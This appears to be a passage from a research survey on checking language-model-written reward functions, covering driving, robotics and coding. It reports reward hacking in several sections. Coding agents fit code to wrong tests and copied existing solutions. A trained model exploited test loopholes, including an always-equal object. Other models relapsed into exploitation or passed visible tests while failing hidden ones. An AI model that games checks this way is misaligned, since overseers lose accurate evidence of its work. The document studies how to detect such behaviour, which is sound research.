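GPT-5's errors as a judge also reflect these conflicts. It missed two cases in which agents had written wrong code to match a wrong test, because it could not see the tests and the code looked like an honest mistake. Two of its false alarms involved programs that calculated the right answer and then set the number of decimal places to suit the tests. A designer who wants consistent labels has to decide in advance whether the text or the tests take priority, and show the judge both.

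### Compared with robot rewards

Labelled programs provide a more reliable standard than anything available for robot rewards. A contest program's label doesn't depend on one viewer's taste, and researchers can check a test suite against millions of programs without training a policy. To check whether reward code ranks behaviours correctly, a robot designer may have a few hundred human comparisons, or only a vision-language model's evaluations.

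But tests that examine only the finished program have the same weakness as the check that let a humanoid robot throw its package. They ignore how the result was achieved, so they cannot distinguish a copied repair from an original one. In the Qwen Team's training data, 72% of attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed, versus 60% of all attempts. After the team filtered out poor tasks and began monitoring the agents' actions, the share of benchmark tasks solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

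The labelled answers also come mostly from old problems, and past mistakes may not resemble those that training will produce. In He and colleagues' samples, 14.9% of wrong programs by people failed because they were too slow, compared with 30.0% of those by language models. A suite tuned on human mistakes might therefore contain too few large inputs. *AetherCode* (2025) reports tests that accept every right program and reject every wrong one, but this result covers only the programs in its own collection.

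As with a video judge, the remedy is to label answers that training has just produced. For old contest problems, the contest's website can often check whether the answers are right, as it did for many of the programs in He and colleagues' study. For a new task that exists only as a written description, someone has to decide which answers are right before anyone can calculate either rate.

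## What do these measures miss when no human has written a reward for the task?

An expert-written reward gives an evaluator an expected level of performance, a list of things someone thought worth rewarding or penalising, and an opinion formed independently of the language model.

If a robot succeeds at a new task in 60% of runs, that figure doesn't show whether the task is hard or the reward is bad. The Gran Turismo researchers took their collision limits from GT Sophy but had nothing comparable to use for drifting. An expert's reward also works as a checklist. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a driving reward may have to cover, including progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Code without a fuel term can look complete until someone compares it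 with a reward that has one. If one language model writes the reward and another judges the result, both may misread the task in the same way, which a human-written reward would have exposed.

Without a human-written reward for comparison, an evaluator can check the generated reward only against the instruction, some recorded behaviour and one or more trained policies, and each of these checks can miss a fault.

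### Wishes that nobody wrote down

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The reward used a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar and ignored the cost of treatment. Agents with larger neural networks reduced this risk more than agents with smaller ones but used more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, treatment by the larger networks cost more overall. At those prices, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one emergency visit for about every 4,200 units used.

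A reward that ignores the cost of insulin may suit a patient who can easily afford it and wants the lowest risk, but not one who wants the lowest bill. An instruction to keep blood sugar safe doesn't mention money, so code that followed it exactly would leave out the cost. The agent would pass a check on blood sugar, and nothing in the instruction would prompt a model judge to consider the price.

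In driving, there is no single answer even to whose wishes should count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in the reward, and note that preferences differ between regions. As of 2021, they had found no research on how to measure a reward's agreement with such interests. The trajectory alignment coefficient now measures this agreement, but only for the person or group whose ranking the evaluator has collected.

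### Situations that nobody recorded

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. The engineer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible, but doesn't think of lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives through it.

Here are two rewards the engineer might have written. Both give 20 for reaching the target and subtract 1 for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass. Reward A ignores lava, and reward B subtracts 50 for each square. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

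| Route to the target | Recorded? | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dirt | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| 4 dirt, 2 grass | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 4 grass | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| 3 dirt, 1 lava | No | 17 | −33 |

If a person ranks the three recorded routes in the order shown, both rewards have a trajectory alignment coefficient of 1. If a recording of the lava route is added and the person ranks it last, reward B still scores 1, but reward A drops to 0 because it gets three of the six pairs right and three wrong.

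More recordings of dirt and grass wouldn't reveal the difference between a reward that penalizes lava and one that doesn't, and neither would training a policy on each reward in a place without lava. As Wulfe and colleagues point out, a trained policy tests a reward only on the transitions that the policy makes. Anyone who read the generated reward alongside an expert's reward with a lava penalty would see the omission, even if no robot had ever been near lava.

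### When a bad policy comes from bad training

A robot may fail because of poor training even when its reward is good, so one bad run can be weak evidence against the reward code, as it was for the one-legged Hopper. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence can depend on when an evaluator compares the rewards.

One method copies a partly trained policy several times, trains each copy briefly with a different candidate reward, and scores all the copies with the same measure of success. Since the copies start out identical, earlier training can't explain differences in their scores. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, comparisons early in training were unstable or favoured a dense reward that helps barely trained policies. Only later comparisons consistently favoured a reward that followed the task more closely.

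An evaluator who trained policies on the more faithful reward from the start would probably have rejected it, because their average final success score over eight runs was 0.022. A short warm-up on the dense reward raised this to 0.163. Extra training on the faithful reward, using as much compute as the comparisons, raised the best score reached during training but left the final score at 0.019. The warm-up also helped with two sets of model-written rewards, raising the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in the other. Results varied widely between runs, and Wu and colleagues don't recommend one schedule for every task.

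The method needs a measure of success, which a new task may not have, and some policies that succeed. On a cube-stacking task, every policy failed, so the comparison produced no ranking. Comparing returns with a hand-steered run would avoid both problems, but steering a one-legged robot through a back flip would be very difficult.

### When a good policy comes from weak training

The opposite mistake, approving a faulty reward, is more dangerous. It can happen when a reward has a serious loophole that a weak agent never finds, so the policy looks good. To study this, Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards in 2022 for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on each faulty reward and scored the results with a separate reward that they treated as correct.

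Five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse true performance as the networks grew. In four of these, performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of these rewards was for a car joining a highway. The true aim was mainly to keep journeys short, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while those with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged.

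Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops and blocks the ramp, the others travel at 25, and the average speed is 20 × 25/21 = 23.8. The faulty reward, average speed, therefore ranks blocking the ramp above merging. Over one kilometre, everyone's journey takes 50 seconds if the car merges. If it blocks the ramp, and 20 drivers take 40 seconds while the last takes ten minutes, the average journey takes 67 seconds.

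The reward had this fault at every network size. An evaluator who tested it only with small networks would have seen cars merging properly and had little reason to expect the change from the trend up to that point. Comparing the two rewards on recorded runs might not have helped either. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the faulty reward and the true one were positively correlated, even where optimising the faulty one did harm. The highway reward was the exception, with a negative correlation.

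Longer training, like a larger network, can expose a fault in a reward. In Riverraid, a reward that penalised jerky movement too little improved true performance early in training but reduced it later. Larger networks hadn't exposed this kind of fault in the same game, so a reward that passes one test of harder optimisation can still fail another.

This mistake is easy to make in many searches, because they evaluate candidate rewards after short training and then train longer on the winner. The Gran Turismo search, for example, gave its final cars five times as much training as the candidates. Knox and colleagues suspected that human designers usually work this way too.

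### What later studies found

A similar pattern appeared in language models that write programs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on contest problems whose tests had three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They measured true performance with a complete test suite that they did not use in training.

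The score on the faulty tests rose to 0.86, while the true score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Programs that passed the faulty tests while failing almost all the proper ones became common only around step 164. An evaluator who stopped at step 100 would have seen the model at its best and approved the faulty tests. This experiment varied the length of training rather than the size of the model, so it supports the general finding but doesn't repeat the 2022 experiment.

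A trial on easy tasks may also fail to expose a loophole that harder tasks would. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that went back to exploiting the reward after a period of solving problems properly, and traces the relapse to a shortage of reward for proper solutions. When two small models were given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly, but Llama-3.2-3B still relapsed. Limiting how many correct solutions counted in each update made both models relapse sooner.

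However, more capable models don't always behave worse. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests that combined those features as the specification required. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared, and giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably shrink it. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it probably comes from agents that tried to meet the specification and wrote parts that don't work together.

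These results fit with those on traffic because greater capability does most harm when the behaviour with the highest reward is bad. This is true on the highway, where a stronger agent is more likely to find the bad behaviour. In coding, a working program passes all the visible tests, so a stronger agent can get full marks by doing the job properly.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of model size from published rates of reward hacking, because training, prompts and tasks also differ between the models. It does cite a comparison within one model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

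In theory, too, stronger selection by a faulty reward doesn't always reduce true performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that equals the true one plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of many answers does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true performance either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. The theorem doesn't specify where the reversal happens, so a designer who has seen only improvement can't tell whether stronger selection will eventually make performance worse.

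This suggests a way to check reward code without a reference reward. Before relying on the code, one could train a larger network on it, or train for much longer than planned, and look for a change in behaviour. The experiments above show that harder training can expose faults, but they used a true reward or hidden tests to detect the damage. Without either, somebody has to watch the policies. Harder training is still a proposal as a routine check on model-written reward code.

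### Sanity checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks that require no reference reward or new training. They applied the checks to rewards from 19 papers on autonomous driving and examined ten of those papers closely, mostly by writing to their authors.

| What the check looks for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the task | 13 of 19 rewards clearly used shaping |
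| Outcomes in the wrong order | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 required driving as safe as a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes that training finds | One car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing considerations | No count; one example is passengers' comfort |
| Considerations counted twice | No count; a collision penalty and a repair bill may overlap |
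| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 designs whose authors described the process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. None of the eight closely examined papers whose rewards used shaping separated the shaping from the true reward or showed that it left the task unchanged.

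The check on risk extends the comparison of a crash with staying parked. Take the self-driving car with a return of 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers put the outcomes in the right order, so the reward passes the simpler check. If q is the chance of a crash, driving has an expected return of

10 × (1 − q) − 50 × q = 10 − 60q

Parking has a return of 0, so driving ranks higher under this reward whenever the crash risk q is below 10/60, or one in six.

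To express this as a distance, Knox and colleagues assume that a crash happens halfway through a journey. At a risk of one in six, the car completes five journeys and half of a sixth for each crash, or 5.5 journeys. If each journey is 10 km, one crash every 55 km is acceptable under this reward.

The same equation gives the penalty needed for a stricter standard. For a maximum risk of q, the crash must have a return of −10 × (1 − q)/q. This return is −9,990 for a risk of one in a thousand and about −10 million for one in a million. Calculating the risk that a penalty allows is more reliable than judging the penalty by its size, because a penalty of 50 may look severe beside a reward of 10.

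Nine published rewards allowed this analysis. By the researchers' rough estimate, even the strictest would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so it doesn't need to meet the standards for public roads.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty in training and raising it to its true value as the car improves, because a huge penalty from the start might teach a beginner never to move. This would keep the true reward separate from the help given to a learner, but they did not test it.

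The checks work just as well on code from a language model. Knox and colleagues suggest testing a suspected loophole by taking a recorded run, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two runs. For the cabinet function, that means comparing the run that holds the door at 79 degrees with the same run plus one final push.

But somebody has to think of the outcomes to compare and decide how much risk is acceptable. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and judged this one impractical to apply by hand because driving is so complex. It suggested starting from software that automatically generates dangerous traffic situations, but reported no test of the idea.

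### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot should not take its reward literally. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and gives that evidence weight only in the kind of environment for which the designer wrote it. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true return of the behaviour the written reward produces in the design environment, and β sets how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

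For the robot crossing dirt and grass, suppose the engineer wrote reward A, which ignores lava. When there is no lava, reward A leads to the dirt route, which is worth 12 whether the engineer's true wishes match A or B. The engineer is therefore equally likely to write A in either case, so the written reward is no evidence about lava. If the robot considered A and B equally likely beforehand, it still does afterwards.

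The robot then chooses the route with the best worst case. The lava route could be worth 17 or −33, while the dirt route is worth 12 in either case, so the robot takes the dirt route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes an alternative that favours actions whose value varies little between the plausible rewards.

In small simulated grids with lava in about 5% of squares, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors had always agreed during design but disagreed about lava. The literal robot relied on the sensor that mistook lava for the target, while the robot using the method went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Results were worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into familiar types, because the classifier could label lava as a target before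 the robot began to plan.

The method has drawbacks. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. Their version also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features and uses a simple model of designers' mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take other forms, as long as the Bayesian calculation remains feasible.

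Inverse reward design is harder to apply to model-written code because it assumes that the writer knows the true aim and has chosen a reward that serves it in the design environment. A language model that misread the instruction meets neither condition. The assumption is more reasonable if the person who gave the instruction has watched the trained robot and approved its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated designer rather than a language model, so applying the method to generated reward code remains a proposal.

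### Asking for several rewards

A designer without a second opinion could ask a language model for several reward functions and see where they differ. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, measure something like this. Their system samples several functions and gives each reward term an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − (samples with a closely similar term) / (all samples)

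If 14 of 16 functions contain a term for approaching the handle, the term's uncertainty is 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. A term that appears in only one function has an uncertainty of 0.94.

Yang and colleagues use the score so that their system can skip near-duplicate functions and spend more effort tuning the weights of unusual terms, which are sometimes useful. They evaluated the system on 35 tasks by how well its policies performed and how much simulation it needed. The score doesn't test faithfulness. A term that every function leaves out has no score, so the method can't reveal a consideration that the model always misses.

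Agreement between reward functions is convincing only if they could have made mistakes independently. If each of five functions has a 20% chance of misreading the instruction in a particular way, and the mistakes are independent, all five will make that mistake only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If the mistake comes from an ambiguity that the model always resolves the same way, the chance stays at 20%. In Gran Turismo, all 200 generated rewards had terms for the same three considerations, so generating more samples may add very little independent evidence.

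Comparing how reward functions rank recordings would come closer to testing faithfulness than comparing their terms. Muslimani and colleagues note that the trajectory alignment coefficient can compare two reward functions with each other. A designer could therefore find pairs of recordings that generated rewards rank in opposite orders, and show those to a person. This would direct human attention to where it matters most, but these studies have not tested whether such disagreement predicts unfaithful code.

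Related methods use uncertainty for other purposes. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to make reward design more consistent and less repetitive. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward when multiple estimates of it, or human raters, disagree. It deals with rewards learned from people's judgements, not reward code.

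### Planting faults to test the detector

Passing a check is weak evidence that a function is correct unless the designer knows how often the check misses faults. Suppose half of all generated functions are faulty, and a check catches 60% of the faulty ones and never raises a false alarm. Among functions that pass, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, are faulty. Designers can measure a check's catch rate by planting known faults and counting how many it finds.

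Pan and colleagues did this for detectors that examine policies. They took policies of different sizes trained on the faulty traffic and epidemic rewards, and one author labelled each as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. The detectors had no access to the true reward. They compared how each policy would act with how one trusted policy of moderate quality would act in the same situations, using two standard distances between probability distributions.

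The table shows how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Planted fault | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging: only part of the road monitored | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging: speed in place of journey time | 53% | 55% | 71% |
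| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic: political cost ignored | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one fault (the 60% in the last row is 59.5% before rounding). The best detector for one fault was often poor for another, so a designer who doesn't know the fault can't know which detector to use. The test was also small, with 13 policies in the epidemic task, which make only 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy. The detectors also need a trusted policy for comparison, which is itself a kind of reference, and they may flag a policy that acts differently because it is better.

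A detector for language models did better on the three planted loopholes in the contest tests. During training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model known examples of cheating programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it and how it got past the tests. Among versions of the model that were cheating less than 5% of the time, those that explained the tricks well cheated 37% of the time 20 training steps later, compared with 5% for those that explained them poorly.

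This is a useful early warning, but it works only if the policy is a language model that can answer questions and someone already has examples of cheating. A walking robot can't explain its gait, and people may not know what the loopholes are in a new task.

A designer could test checks on reward code by planting faults in it. They could reverse a sign, remove a term or let a bonus be collected repeatedly, then see whether a reader, a model critic or a video judge notices. This remains a proposal, since the studies above planted faults to test detectors of bad policies. Planted faults are also likely to resemble mistakes the designer already knows about, and a check may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

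### Is a human reference worth having?

Not having a human-written reference reward matters less if the reference would have been wrong. More than half of the practitioners Booth and colleagues studied wrote a faulty reward, and most of the driving rewards were also faulty. A designer with no reference would at least not mistake agreement with a faulty one for evidence of safety.

A faulty reference reward can still help expose faults in generated code, but only where their faults differ. Step-by-step bonuses that outweigh the reward for reaching the goal are common in rewards written by both people and language models, so a human-written reward may be a less independent check than it seems.

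People can also supply a standard without writing a reward. Judging that a parked car is better than a crashed one is far easier than choosing weights for speed, distance and damage, and Knox and colleagues needed only that judgement to find the fault in the driving rewards.
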